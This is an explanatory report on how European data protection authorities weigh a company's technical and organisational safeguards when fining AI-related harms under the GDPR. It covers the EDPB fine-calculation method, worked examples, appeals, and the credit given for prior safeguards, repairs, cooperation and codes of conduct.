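# How Enforcers Weigh Organizational Safeguards When Fining AI-Related Harms

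## Data protection fines and the AI cases they reach

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people, and in Europe public authorities can fine companies that break it. The main statute is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which has applied since May 2018; the United Kingdom has its own version. Many AI systems use personal data, so when one harms people, the regulator able to fine the company is often a data protection authority. In setting the fine, the authority must consider the technical and organisational measures the company took to prevent or limit harm, such as age checks, human review, access controls, testing and staff training. A company deciding how much to spend on these safeguards will want to know whether they would reduce its fine if its AI system caused harm anyway.

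### Fines, damages and orders

An administrative fine is a sum that a public authority requires an organisation to pay for breaking a rule, without a criminal trial. Each EU country has at least one data protection authority, an independent public body that can investigate and fine. In Denmark, the authority only proposes the amount, and a court sets it. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main European establishment takes the lead. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French authority received a complaint against Uber from French drivers in 2020. The complaint led to a Dutch fine because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

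A data protection authority can fine a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, or a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. After a data breach affecting 42 Latvian municipalities, the Latvian authority reprimanded the municipalities, which were the controllers, but fined their IT supplier, the processor, €300,000 for poor security. The company that puts an AI system to use is normally the controller for that use, which *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 study of human oversight, treats as relatively clear. A developer that trains a model on personal data can also be a controller for the training.

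Fines go to the state, while damages go to the injured person, who claims them in court under Article 82 GDPR. Damages, unlike fines, require proof of a loss. A University of Groningen textbook treats fines as public enforcement and court claims as private enforcement. The same incident can lead to both.

Apart from fining, an authority's main power is to impose corrective measures. The European Data Protection Board's annual report for 2025 lists these as warnings, reprimands, orders to comply, and limits or bans on using data (EDPB, 2026). Under *Article 83 General conditions for imposing administrative fines*, an authority may fine in addition to such measures or instead of them, and every fine must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive. In June 2025 the Irish authority imposed fines of €550,000 on the country's Department of Social Protection over facial matching in a public registration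 scheme. It also ordered the department to stop processing the biometric data within nine months unless it could find a lawful basis. The order was probably more serious than the fines because it could end the facial matching.

The law firm Bird & Bird's *Guide to the GDPR* lists ignoring a regulator's order among the infringements subject to the higher maximum fine. That maximum is €20 million or, for a company, 4 percent of worldwide turnover if that is greater.

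### What the law counts as harm

The GDPR uses the term "damage" for harm. Article 82 covers material damage, such as lost money, and non-material damage, such as distress. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add physical damage and give discrimination, identity theft, financial loss, and a ruined reputation as examples of what misuse of data can lead to.

Courts have considered how much distress claimants must show to receive compensation. The law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) describes a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted fear and annoyance as damage if the claimant proves both the feelings and their link to the breach. The English Court of Appeal has dropped the requirement that distress reach a threshold of seriousness, though the fear must be objectively justified. Ireland's Supreme Court said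 people claiming for distress alone should expect very modest awards.

A driver who loses income because software blocked their account has suffered damage, and so has someone with a proven and reasonable fear that strangers hold their records. A breach of the rules is not in itself damage, but it is what authorities fine. An authority can therefore fine a company for an insecure database even if nobody has broken into it, but not for a harmful chatbot answer if the company broke no data protection rule. When the authority judges how serious an infringement was, Article 83 requires it to consider how many people the infringement affected and how much damage they suffered.

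### Why AI harms fall under this law

The GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, whether a human or an AI system processes it. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement* (2026) calls it the EU's first effective enforcement framework for AI in practice, well ahead of the AI Act.

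Data protection law first applies to AI when developers train models on text and images that include personal data, which requires a legal basis. Their duties can continue after training. In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people may be able to extract the data.

In 2022 the Spanish data protection authority fined a financial institution €3 million for unlawfully building commercial profiles of people without giving them enough information. Article 22 GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2025 the Hamburg authority relied on it to fine a finance company €492,000. The company's algorithms had rejected credit card applications from customers with good credit ratings, and the company then failed to explain the refusals properly. *Discrimination,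 artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out that the word "solely" narrows the article considerably, since many decisions that rely heavily on software also involve a person.

Facial recognition has drawn some of the sternest decisions because biometric data receive special protection. The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for collecting photographs of faces to run a recognition service for clients such as intelligence and investigative agencies. Authorities also pay close attention to the protection of children. The Italian authority fined the developer of a companion chatbot €5 million, partly because it claimed to exclude minors but had no adequate age checks.

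GDPR fines do not cover every AI harm. The regulation does not apply to anonymous information, purely household activities, data about the dead, or national security, and a separate directive covers police work. If a model gives an engineer a wrong load figure and a bridge collapses as a result, people may die without anyone breaking data protection law.

### The safeguards the GDPR requires

Four articles of the GDPR set out most of what the law means by technical and organisational measures.

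Article 24 of the GDPR sets the general duty. The controller must take measures suited to the nature of the processing and the risks to people, keep them up to date, and be able to show that it complies with the regulation. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications might train the staff who review refusals, give them authority to overturn the system's decisions, and record how often they do.

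Article 25 requires data protection by design and by default. The controller must build in protection both when it plans a system and when it runs it, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The default settings must limit processing to the data each purpose needs. For example, a chatbot could keep conversations out of its training data unless the user chooses otherwise.

Article 32 concerns security and binds processors as well as controllers. Its listed measures include encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident, and regular testing of the measures. A company that stores chat logs could restrict which employees can open them, and test whether a cleverly worded prompt makes the model reveal another user's details.

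Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk. It must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks, and set out measures to address them. *Discrimination, intelligence artificielle et decisions algorithmiques* (2025) notes that fully automated decisions with legal or similar effects always need an assessment, a rule that covers many AI systems that make decisions about people. The law firm CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) cites the case of Aena, the Spanish airport operator, as a warning about using facial recognition with insufficient assessments.

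These safeguards are all compulsory, and skipping an impact assessment is itself an infringement. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) places failures on design, record-keeping and impact assessments in the lower class of fines, with a maximum of 2 percent of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher. An authority that lowers a fine because a company did its assessment properly is rewarding it for something it had to do anyway, and not all authorities have been willing to do that.

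### How much authorities fine, and how seldom over AI

Before the GDPR, some countries capped data protection fines at a couple of thousand euros. The largest GDPR fine so far is the €1.2 billion that the Irish authority imposed on Meta in May 2023 for sending European users' data to the United States.

Estimates of total data protection fines differ. DLA Piper counts €7.1 billion between May 2018 and January 2026. CMS, whose database held 3,062 fines in March 2026, counts about €6.11 billion. Much of the gap probably comes from a €746 million fine on Amazon that a Luxembourg court set aside in March 2026. DLA Piper's figure for France may also include fines under other privacy laws. Both firms rely on what authorities make public, and CMS thinks the true number of cases is significantly higher.

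The EDPB's official country table for 2025 adds up to 2,161 fines worth €1.161 billion, though the total in the sentence introducing it is €1.146 billion.

| Country | Fines in 2025 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
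| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €870 |
| All 30 countries | 2,161 | €1,161.0 million | €537,000 |

Ireland and France account for about 88 percent of the total value of fines. A single Irish fine, €530 million against TikTok over transfers of data to China, makes up 46 percent. The other 28 countries issued 2,073 fines averaging about €69,000, so the overall average is unrepresentative of most fines. Large technology companies with European headquarters in Dublin face much larger fines than a hospital or a shop.

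Little of this money came from AI cases. The EDPB's table does not separate them, and CMS describes AI-related processing as an emerging area of enforcement. The Hamburg credit card fine and the Irish facial matching fines add up to €1.04 million, less than a thousandth of the year's total. Generative AI has produced even less. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found only one final decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT launched. That decision was an Italian fine of €15 million, which the Court of Rome annulled in March 2026.

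In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes software that suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, cutting off their income from Uber. Toby Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, ranked the fine second only to Meta's. The authority's case concerned full automation and did not depend on how sophisticated the software was, so whether to call it an AI fine is partly a matter of judgment. Together with a €403 million Irish fine on Google in September over location data, it already brings the 2026 total above that for all of 2025.

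Counting fines also misses most of what authorities do about AI. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) covers its supervision of AI products through engagement and recommendations. In announcing the report, the Commission said such contacts had increased significantly. Pressure from authorities can change products quickly without a fine. Within weeks of a temporary Italian ban in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a training opt-out and an age check to ChatGPT. Meta delayed training its models on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year after talks with the Commission.

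### Appeals

The fine an authority announces is often not the final amount. Companies regularly challenge large fines, and DLA Piper notes successful appeals in most of the countries it surveys. Meta is appealing against its €1.2 billion fine, and Uber is also appealing against its fine. In 2025 the EDPB was a party to 15 cases before the EU courts, most of them attempts to annul its binding decisions in disputes between national authorities.

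Amazon's case shows how long the uncertainty can last. The Luxembourg authority imposed the fine in 2021, a court upheld it in March 2025, and a year later the country's Administrative Court set it aside and sent the matter back. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the judges largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but found that the authority had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault, either intentionally or through negligence, or whether the fine was proportionate.

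Courts have also changed smaller fines. A Portuguese court cut a fine on Lisbon's city council from €1.25 million to €738,000. In Denmark, a district court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300, but on appeal the High Court raised the fine to about €200,700 because it based the amount on the turnover of the whole corporate group.

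## How a fine is calculated, step by step

Europe's data protection authorities agreed a common five-step method for calculating fines in the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). An authority decides which conduct it is fining, sets a starting amount, adjusts that amount for aggravating and mitigating factors, identifies the legal maximum, and checks that the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Turnover matters early in this method. It also mattered in the ILVA case, where the fine grew about fifteenfold once the Danish High Court counted the turnover of the whole corporate group. A company's safeguards can affect the fine at several steps, though they raise it more readily than they lower it.

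The authorities published a draft in May 2022 and adopted the final text a year later. According to *Europe* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Gibson Dunn, the board decided in September 2025 that a Court of Justice ruling on group turnover did not require changes to the text. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, sets out a separate method in its *Data Protection Fining Guidance*.

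The common method leaves authorities a lot of freedom. The EDPB wants to harmonise the starting points and the reasoning, but accepts that final sums will differ. An authority does not have to publish its exact starting amount or put a figure on each factor, but it must explain how serious it found the infringement, which turnover it used, and which factors counted for or against the company. Two years after the method was finalised, CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2025) still described national practices as "anything but fully harmonised".

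### Which conduct the authority fines

A company can break several rules with a single AI system. For example, it might train a chatbot on customers' messages without a legal basis, tell nobody, and ignore customers who ask what data it holds about them. The authority first decides whether this is one course of conduct or several, because the answer determines how many legal maximums apply.

If the infringements concern the same or linked uses of data, Article 83(3) caps the total fine at the maximum for the most serious one. In one of the EDPB's examples, a data broker collects shoppers' purchase histories to predict how they will vote or whether they will quit their jobs. The broker keeps the project out of its records, does not inform the shoppers and ignores their requests for access. The EDPB treats all of this as one course of conduct, and the chatbot company's infringements very probably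 form one too. The authority must still take every infringement into account when it chooses a sum below the cap.

Unrelated infringements get separate fines, each with its own maximum. In another example, a public building authority commits three separate infringements: it asks about a job applicant's politics, demands excessive information from its suppliers, and fails to report a hack of citizens' data. The hack itself does not lead to a fine, because the hacker got in despite adequate security and strong encryption.

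The authority must also deal with rules that overlap. Poor security can infringe both Article 32, which requires organisations to secure data, and Article 5, which lists security among the GDPR's basic principles and has a higher maximum fine. The EDPB says that an authority should apply only one of two rules if they overlap completely in the case at hand, and may apply both if they overlap in part. In August 2026 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined the Health Service Executive, the country's public health service, over its storage of paper patient records. It imposed one fine of €300,000 for infringing the security principle and Article 32 together, another €300,000 for infringing the rule on how long an organisation may keep data, and €45,000 for infringing the rules on reporting a breach to the authority and the people affected.

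### The starting amount

The authority first determines the infringement's tier. The lower tier has a maximum fine of €10 million or 2 percent of turnover and includes security failures. The upper tier has a maximum of €20 million or 4 percent and covers violations of the basic principles, the need for a legal basis, the special protection of sensitive data, and people's rights over their data. In both tiers, the higher figure applies.

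Within the tier, the authority decides how serious the infringement was. It considers how many people were affected, the damage they suffered, what the company did with the data and for how long, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and how sensitive the data were. The EDPB allows authorities to give more weight to processing that evaluates people or leads to decisions against them, processing at the core of the company's business, and cases involving children, employees or patients. Many AI products fit more than one of these descriptions.

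The authority then rates the seriousness of the infringement as low, medium or high. A low rating leads to a starting amount of up to 10 percent of the legal maximum, a medium rating to between 10 and 20 percent, and a high rating to between 20 and 100 percent. In the guidelines' examples, an online shop that answers one in twenty access requests up to three months late gets a low rating, and a phone company that gives the numbers of 4 million customers to telemarketers, against the advice of its own data protection officer, gets a high one. The high band is eight times as wide as either of the others, so the starting amount is hardest to predict when an infringement is rated high.

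These starting amounts would be far too large for small companies, so an authority may reduce them. The table shows the share of the starting amount that remains and the resulting range for an upper-tier infringement of medium seriousness.

| Annual turnover | Share that remains | Upper tier, medium seriousness |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2 to 0.4% | €4,000 to €16,000 |
| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3 to 2% | €6,000 to €80,000 |
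| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5 to 10% | €30,000 to €400,000 |
| €50 million to €100 million | 8 to 20% | €160,000 to €800,000 |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15 to 50% | €300,000 to €2 million |
| €250 million to €500 million | 40 to 100% | €800,000 to €4 million |
| Above €500 million | No reduction | 0.4 to 0.8% of turnover |

Above €500 million in annual turnover, the percentage maximum exceeds the fixed maximum, so the starting amount already rises with the company's turnover. The reductions are optional, and an authority can skip them if the resulting fine would be too small to deter.

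A hypothetical AI company with a turnover of €300 million left users' chatbot conversations open to employees who had no need to read them. The authority finds that this infringed the security principle in Article 5, which falls in the upper tier of fines. Four percent of turnover is €12 million, which is less than €20 million, so the maximum is €20 million. The authority rates the infringement as medium and sets the amount at 15 percent of the maximum, or €3 million. It then reduces that to 60 percent because of the company's size, which gives a starting amount of €1.8 million.

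Small differences in these assumptions change the amount substantially. If the authority relied only on Article 32, the same percentages would give €900,000. If it rated the seriousness of the upper-tier infringement as high, the starting amount would be between €2.4 million and €12 million.

If the company belonged to a group with a turnover of €3 billion, the maximum would rise to €120 million and the size reduction would no longer apply, so the same 15 percent would give €18 million. According to the law journal eucrim, the Court of Justice ruled in the ILVA case that authorities may use group turnover to set the maximum but must base the actual fine on the circumstances of the case. Under the common method, the actual fine is hard to separate from the maximum because the starting amount is a percentage of it.

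The fine also depends on when the authority decides, because it uses turnover from the financial year before the decision, not the year of the infringement. If the AI company had a turnover of only €30 million when employees were reading the conversations, the starting amount after a prompt decision would have been between €45,000 and €300,000. Rapid growth during a long investigation could cost it well over a million euros.

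### Aggravating and mitigating factors

In the third step, the authority considers the remaining factors in Article 83(2), such as the company's record, its cooperation, and what it did to limit the damage. Each factor can raise the fine, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

In paragraph 71 of the guidelines, the EDPB rules out setting these increases or decreases in advance through tables or percentages. From a starting amount of €1.8 million, one authority could take off €50,000 for a prompt repair and another could take off €500,000 for the same repair, and both would have followed the method.

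The guidelines include four invented cases with fine amounts, along with a warning not to treat the amounts as precedents. In three of them the fine goes up. For a sports club with a turnover of €150 million, which used facial recognition at its entrance after an earlier fine for fingerprint scanning, the fine rises from €2 million to €2.6 million. It rises from €100,000 to €130,000 for a credit rating agency that charged people for access to their own data, and from €150,000 to €200,000 for a company that sold contact details without consent, in both cases because the company had profited. The only reduction, about 13 percent, from €260,000 to €225,000, is for a car rental platform that helped customers replace their identity documents after a breach and paid the fees.

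Even the starting amounts in these examples call for some caution. The EDPB describes the sports club's €2 million as "at the very top of the category", but its annex gives a range of €600,000 to €10 million for a highly serious upper-tier infringement by a company of that size.

Much of what a well-run company does has no effect on the fine, because the law already requires it. This includes keeping a clean record, cooperating with an investigation in the ordinary way, obeying an earlier order and reporting a data breach on time. To get a reduction, a company has to do more, such as cooperate in a way that spares people further harm or report an infringement it had no duty to report. Following an approved code of conduct may also reduce the fine, but if the company broke the code and this contributed to the infringement, the authority can treat that as an aggravating factor.

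A poor record, in contrast, does count against a company, and an earlier safeguard failure can increase the fine for a later one. In the Health Service Executive case, the Data Protection Commission treated earlier infringements involving weak security and loss of control over paper records as an aggravating factor.

### The legal maximum and the final check

The legal maximum affects the fine mainly through the starting amount, which is a share of it. In the fourth step, the maximum is a ceiling that no increase can exceed. In the worked example, the ceiling is €20 million, far above €1.8 million, so it doesn't change the fine. It matters mostly when an infringement starts high in the top band.

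In the final step, the authority checks whether the total fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive. It may lower the fine for a company that cannot pay, but only in exceptional cases, and a poor financial position is not enough. The company must provide five years of accounts and projections, and prove that the fine would threaten its survival and strip its assets of most of their value.

The authority can also raise the fine if it seems too small to deter, and may apply what the guidelines call a deterrence multiplier, for which they give no figure. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, objected to this part of the draft in *Harmonising enforcement in methods to calculate administrative fines* (2022). It argued that ending a structured analysis with an unexplained multiplier would "defeat the very purpose of the Guidelines".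 The final text kept the multiplier and left its size to each authority.

The complaint is reasonable, even though the industry has an interest in smaller fines. Suppose the authority takes €200,000 off the AI company's €1.8 million because it repaired its access controls quickly, and then multiplies the remainder by 1.5 for deterrence. The fine is €2.4 million instead of €2.7 million, so the repair saved the company €300,000. But the company might never learn this, because the authority does not have to publish the intermediate figures.

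### Where safeguards enter

Safeguards, or their absence, can influence the calculation at five points.

| Point | What the authority considers | Usual effect on the fine |
|---|---|---|
| The infringement itself | Whether the company lacked a safeguard that the law requires | Gives the authority something to fine |
| Seriousness | How many people the failure exposed, and how badly it harmed them | Raises or lowers the starting amount |
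| Negligence | Whether the company failed to adopt policies, follow them or install updates | Raises the starting amount or is neutral |
| Degree of responsibility | How robust the company's design and security measures were | Raises the fine or is neutral |
| Repair | How quickly and effectively the company limited the damage | Can lower the fine |

Missing safeguards are often the whole reason for a fine. CMS lists insufficient technical and organisational measures among the leading reasons for fines. Out-Law's *Meta GDPR fine levied over data protection by design and default* reports that the Irish authority fined Meta €265 million for not building in the protection the law requires, after someone scraped and published a large set of Facebook users' data.

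In principle, good safeguards could reduce a fine most when the authority assesses seriousness. If access controls limit a leak to a hundred users instead of a million, the authority has less damage to weigh and may choose a lower band. In the worked example, moving from medium to low seriousness would cut the starting amount from €1.8 million to at most €1.2 million. This reduction is uncertain because authorities also count the people whom the failure could have affected.

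The EDPB treats negligence as neutral at best when setting a fine. This makes sense because the Court of Justice allows no GDPR fine without intent or negligence, as Rost explains in *Geldbusse im Datenschutz* (2025). Every fined company was therefore at least negligent, so ordinary negligence does not distinguish one from another. The EDPB expects the degree of responsibility to lower a fine only when a company has exceptionally gone beyond its legal obligations.

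Example 5b in the guidelines shows how little an organisation can gain from being generally careful. A hospital has strict rules limiting employees to their own department's patient files, and it has trained its staff in privacy. But it has no procedure for withdrawing old permissions when someone moves to another department. At least 150 of its 3,500 employees have the wrong permissions, which exposes at least 20,000 of its 95,000 patient files. The hospital finds at least 16 instances in which employees used these permissions to open files, and reports the problem itself.

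The authority in the example finds an infringement of Article 32, which falls in the lower tier. It notes that only 16 people were affected, but that the number could have been 20,000, or even 95,000 because the fault was in the system. It gives significant weight to the health data in the files. It considers the hospital negligent only to a low degree, since it had otherwise taken steps to restrict access, and treats this as neutral. The hospital's other successful privacy and security policies make no difference, because the GDPR requires them anyway. The authority rates the infringement as medium, with a starting amount of €1 million to €2 million before any reduction for size.

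The access rules helped the hospital a little. Without them, the authority would probably have found a higher degree of negligence and counted it as aggravating. They helped because they concerned the same risk as the failure; the hospital's unrelated policies had no effect. Similarly, an AI company that leaked chat logs could not expect a lower fine for having thoroughly tested its model for discriminatory answers.

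### Counting a missing safeguard twice

Under paragraph 72 of the guidelines, authorities are to consider each criterion in Article 83(2) only once. If an authority has already raised the starting amount because the data were about health, it cannot raise the fine for the same reason in the third step. The EDPB also says that, in the final check, an authority should not repeat an earlier adjustment for turnover.

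The rule is easy to apply when a circumstance falls under a single criterion, but a missing safeguard can fall under several. In the worked example, the lack of access controls is the infringement, and it also makes the infringement more serious because it exposed more users. The absence of an access policy is a sign of negligence, and weak security measures point to a high degree of responsibility.

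Suppose the authority would have chosen 12 percent of the maximum, but chooses 15 percent because so many users were exposed. The starting amount rises from €1.44 million to €1.8 million. If the authority then adds 20 percent because the company's security was poor, the fine reaches €2.16 million. The same missing controls that led to the fine have also made it 50 percent larger.

Whether this breaks the rule depends on how strictly one reads it. Paragraph 72 concerns criteria, and the authority has used each criterion once, but it has used one fact three times. Elsewhere, the EDPB says that when a company disobeys an earlier order, the authority may treat the disobedience as an aggravating factor or as a separate infringement, but not both. The guidelines contain no similar warning about missing safeguards.

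There is a decent argument for counting the same gap more than once. The finding of an infringement establishes only that the company's security fell short of what the law requires, not whether the company narrowly missed the standard or never tried to meet it, or whether ten people or a million were exposed. An authority that ignored these differences would fine a careless company the same as a careful one. In the Health Service Executive case, the earlier failures were also separate events, so counting them did not punish the same conduct again.

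The argument fails when the aggravating factor adds no new information. Every infringement of Article 32 involves inadequate security, so raising the fine merely because security was inadequate counts the infringement twice. To raise the fine, an authority should have to point to something worse than the minimum needed for an infringement, such as ignored warnings or the absence of any access policy. The hospital example is consistent with this, because the authority found an infringement based on the missing procedure and did not then treat the hospital's low degree of negligence as a reason to increase the fine.

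A company would find it hard to prove that an authority had counted something twice. The decision has to name the factors, so the company can see whether the same gap appears under more than one heading, but it usually cannot see how much each heading added to the fine. Enríquez (2024) had the same difficulty in *A Personal Data Value at Risk (Pd-VaR) approach* when trying to estimate the risk of fines from past decisions, because authorities assess the Article 83(2) criteria as a whole and do not weigh them one by one.

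## Safeguards in place beforehand and repairs made afterwards

Article 83(2) GDPR separates what a company did before an infringement from what it did afterwards. Under point (d), an authority judges how responsible the company was, given the safeguards it already had. Under point (c), it considers what the company did to reduce the damage, and under point (f), how well the company cooperated. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a prompt repair can lower a fine in an ordinary case, but existing safeguards can lower it only in exceptional cases. Industry bodies objected in 2022 that the draft guidelines gave companies too little credit for trying to prevent harm.

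### What an authority can expect of a company

For point (d), the authority looks at the measures the company took under Article 25 (data protection by design) and Article 32 (security). Under paragraph 77 of the EDPB's guidelines, the test is whether the company "did what it could be expected to do", given the nature, purposes and size of the processing. An authority can expect more of a company whose chatbot discusses health with a million people than of a garden centre whose chatbot gives out opening hours, even if both bought the same model from the same developer.

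Under paragraph 78, the authority also assesses how robust the measures were and what risk and damage remained once they were in place, so taking measures is not enough by itself. If an AI company removes names from stored conversations but leaves in street addresses and medical histories, an employee could still work out who many of the users are, so the measure would probably count for little.

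The authority may consider whether the data identified people directly or lacked technical protection such as encryption, but the EDPB warns that such protection "does not necessarily constitute a mitigating factor".

Under paragraph 81, a company's degree of responsibility will probably be an aggravating or neutral factor, and it can be mitigating only if the company has gone "above and beyond" its obligations. The EDPB reasons that the GDPR made companies more accountable than the 1995 directive it replaced did. Weak safeguards therefore raise the fine, and safeguards that meet the legal standard usually leave it unchanged.

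### What counts as above and beyond

The EDPB's section on responsibility has no example of a company that did enough to earn credit. The threshold is hard to find because Articles 25 and 32 require measures appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost, rather than a fixed list of measures that a company could exceed. If a measure is available, affordable and clearly effective against a serious risk, the law probably requires it already.

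A chatbot company with 10 million users might spend €50,000 a year testing whether cleverly worded prompts can extract other people's conversations. It would struggle to show that this went beyond its duty. It would have a better case if it paid outside specialists to attack every new version of the model before release while its competitors tested theirs once a year. But if the competitors did the same, that practice would become part of the state of the art, and the company would no longer get credit for it.

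A company that faces a fine has, by definition, broken a rule. If it broke Article 32, its security fell short somewhere, and it has to argue that it exceeded its duties somewhere else. The hospital in Example 5b of the guidelines had good privacy policies in other areas, but they made no difference.

The argument is easier to make when the infringement and the safeguard concern different things. Suppose a developer trained a model on customers' emails without a legal basis, but first removed identifying details far more thoroughly than usual. The training was still unlawful, but the extra work reduced the risk to customers. An authority could accept that this work went beyond what the law requires, or take it into account earlier, when it rates the seriousness of the infringement.

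### Repairs that earn credit

Point (c) concerns action to reduce the damage people suffered, which is narrower than fixing the system. An AI company that closes a leak after strangers have copied every conversation has ended the infringement, as the law required, but has done little for its users. It would have a stronger claim to credit if it warned users quickly, traced the copies and got them deleted.

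In the EDPB's Example 7b, a car rental platform received a €35,000 reduction in its fine for helping customers replace their identity documents. The authority credited the company's proactive attitude and the effectiveness of its help. But if each replacement cost €40, refunding 875 customers would have cost as much as the company saved on the fine.

Authorities assess repairs by how early they came and how well they worked. Under paragraph 76, a measure that a company takes on its own initiative before it learns of an investigation is more likely to lower the fine than a later one. Suppose a user complains about a leak, the authority opens an investigation on 10 March, and its letter reaches the company on 20 March. If the company discovers the leak itself and warns its users on 15 March, the warning is early enough because the company does not yet know about the investigation. The same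 warning on 25 March would be less likely to lower the fine.

The EDPB does not rule out credit for late repairs, but a chatbot company has a weaker claim to that credit if it adds age checks only after an authority has intervened, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023.

Safeguards that detect problems also have some value under the rule on timing. A company that regularly tests its AI system is more likely to find a fault before anyone complains. The authority may give no credit for the testing itself, since the law requires it, but may give credit for the early repair that the testing made possible.

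### When cooperation is only a duty

Ordinary cooperation neither raises nor lowers a fine because Article 31 GDPR requires it, and a company that refuses to cooperate can receive a separate fine. Only cooperation that spares people harm can lower the fine.

For example, an authority might investigate an employer whose software wrongly rejects job applicants. If the employer only hands over the documents on time, it has done no more than its duty. If it also suspends the software at the authority's request and has staff reconsider every rejected applicant before the jobs are filled, it has a claim to credit under point (f). A company that learned of its problem only from the investigation can claim this credit even if its repair came too late to count for much under point (c).

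Under point (i), a company may also get credit for taking measures beyond those that the authority ordered earlier.

### Proving that the safeguards existed

A company needs evidence to get credit for its safeguards or repairs. Under paragraph 80 of the guidelines, authorities should take into account the documents a company supplies, including in its defence. These can show when the company took its measures, how it implemented them, and whether it was in contact with its suppliers, its data protection officer or the people affected. Dates are especially important for repairs, because the company may have to show that it acted before it knew of the investigation.

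For an AI company, useful records would include dated test results, a log showing when it withdrew an employee's access to conversations, and messages to the supplier that hosts the model. A written policy is weak evidence on its own. The EDPB warns that a compliance system must work in practice and not be a "paper shield". A company cannot avoid responsibility just by showing that employees ignored its code of conduct. Records can also hurt a company, for example if they show that managers ignored a warning from its data protection officer.

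The main ruling on how to judge and prove safeguards is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023). In July 2019, news media revealed that hackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published personal data online. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One woman claimed 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone might misuse her data or even blackmail, assault or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. She appealed, and Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

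The judges held that a breach does not in itself show that the security measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage risks and does not expect them to prevent every breach. If a breach were conclusive proof, an organisation could not show that its measures were appropriate, although Article 24 requires it to be able to do so.

National courts must examine an organisation's security measures in two stages. First they identify the risks of a breach, how likely they were and how serious the consequences could be. Then they decide whether the measures suited those risks, given the state of the art, the costs and the nature of the processing. They must consider how the organisation applied the measures and what effect they had in practice, not only what it intended. For example, a policy of testing a chatbot every month would not help a company much if its test records stopped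 in March and a leak occurred in September.

The court in Sofia had been wrong about the burden of proof. The organisation that controls the data must prove that its security was appropriate. An expert's report is not always necessary, for instance if an independent authority has recently reviewed the measures, and it is not always sufficient, because the national court must reach its own conclusion. An attack by criminals does not excuse the organisation unless it proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

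The case was about damages, so it does not settle who must prove what when an authority imposes a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union described the burden of proof as a rule of general application, which suggests that it also covers fines. However, a fine also requires intent or negligence, and the judgment does not address proof of either. Responding to the draft guidelines, CIPL (2022), a think tank funded by a law firm and 90 member companies, argued that the authority must prove an infringement, citing the presumption of innocence in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

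Both positions could be right. An authority might have to establish that the company was at fault, while the company has to produce evidence about its own safeguards. A company without records would be at a disadvantage either way, because Article 5(2) GDPR requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance.

### Codes of conduct and certificates

A company can also have outsiders check its safeguards. Under the GDPR, an industry body can write a code of conduct and submit it for approval. An accredited monitoring body then checks that members follow the code and can suspend or exclude those that do not. Approved certification schemes serve a similar purpose. Article 83(2)(j) requires authorities to consider whether a company has joined such a code or scheme, but does not specify how much this should count.

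Joining a code of conduct is less likely to reduce a company's fine than it might seem, because an authority can raise the fine if the company broke the code. Codes translate GDPR duties into detailed requirements, so a member that infringes the GDPR in an area its code covers has often broken the code too.

In *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines* (2022), SRIW and SCOPE Europe asked for a firmer commitment on how membership of a code of conduct affects fines. Both have a stake in the matter, since SRIW, a German body, promotes self-regulation in the digital economy, and its Belgian subsidiary SCOPE Europe monitors an EU code for cloud service providers. They proposed that membership should lower the fine by default after ordinary negligence and raise it after gross negligence. They also proposed that there should normally be no fine if a company had followed the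 code and the authority had changed its interpretation of the law without telling anyone.

The last proposal is the most convincing, since the authorities themselves approve the codes and a company should be able to rely on that approval. The default reduction for ordinary negligence is harder to defend because it would apply even if the company had broken the part of the code meant to prevent the harm.

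It is unclear whether any authority has ever lowered a fine because of a code or certificate. None of the guidelines' four hypothetical cases with fine amounts involves one. SRIW and SCOPE Europe had good reason to cite a real reduction in their 2022 comments, four years after the GDPR began to apply, but they mentioned none. A code may be more useful as evidence, since Articles 24 and 32 let a company use its membership of an approved code to help show that it has met its duties.

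### What the consultation changed

The EDPB took comments on its draft until 27 June 2022, and business associations such as Insurance Europe and the French Association of Large Companies responded. Several industry bodies asked for more credit for safeguards and repairs. They included DIGITALEUROPE, which had also objected to the deterrence multiplier, and the marketing industry body FEDMA (2022).

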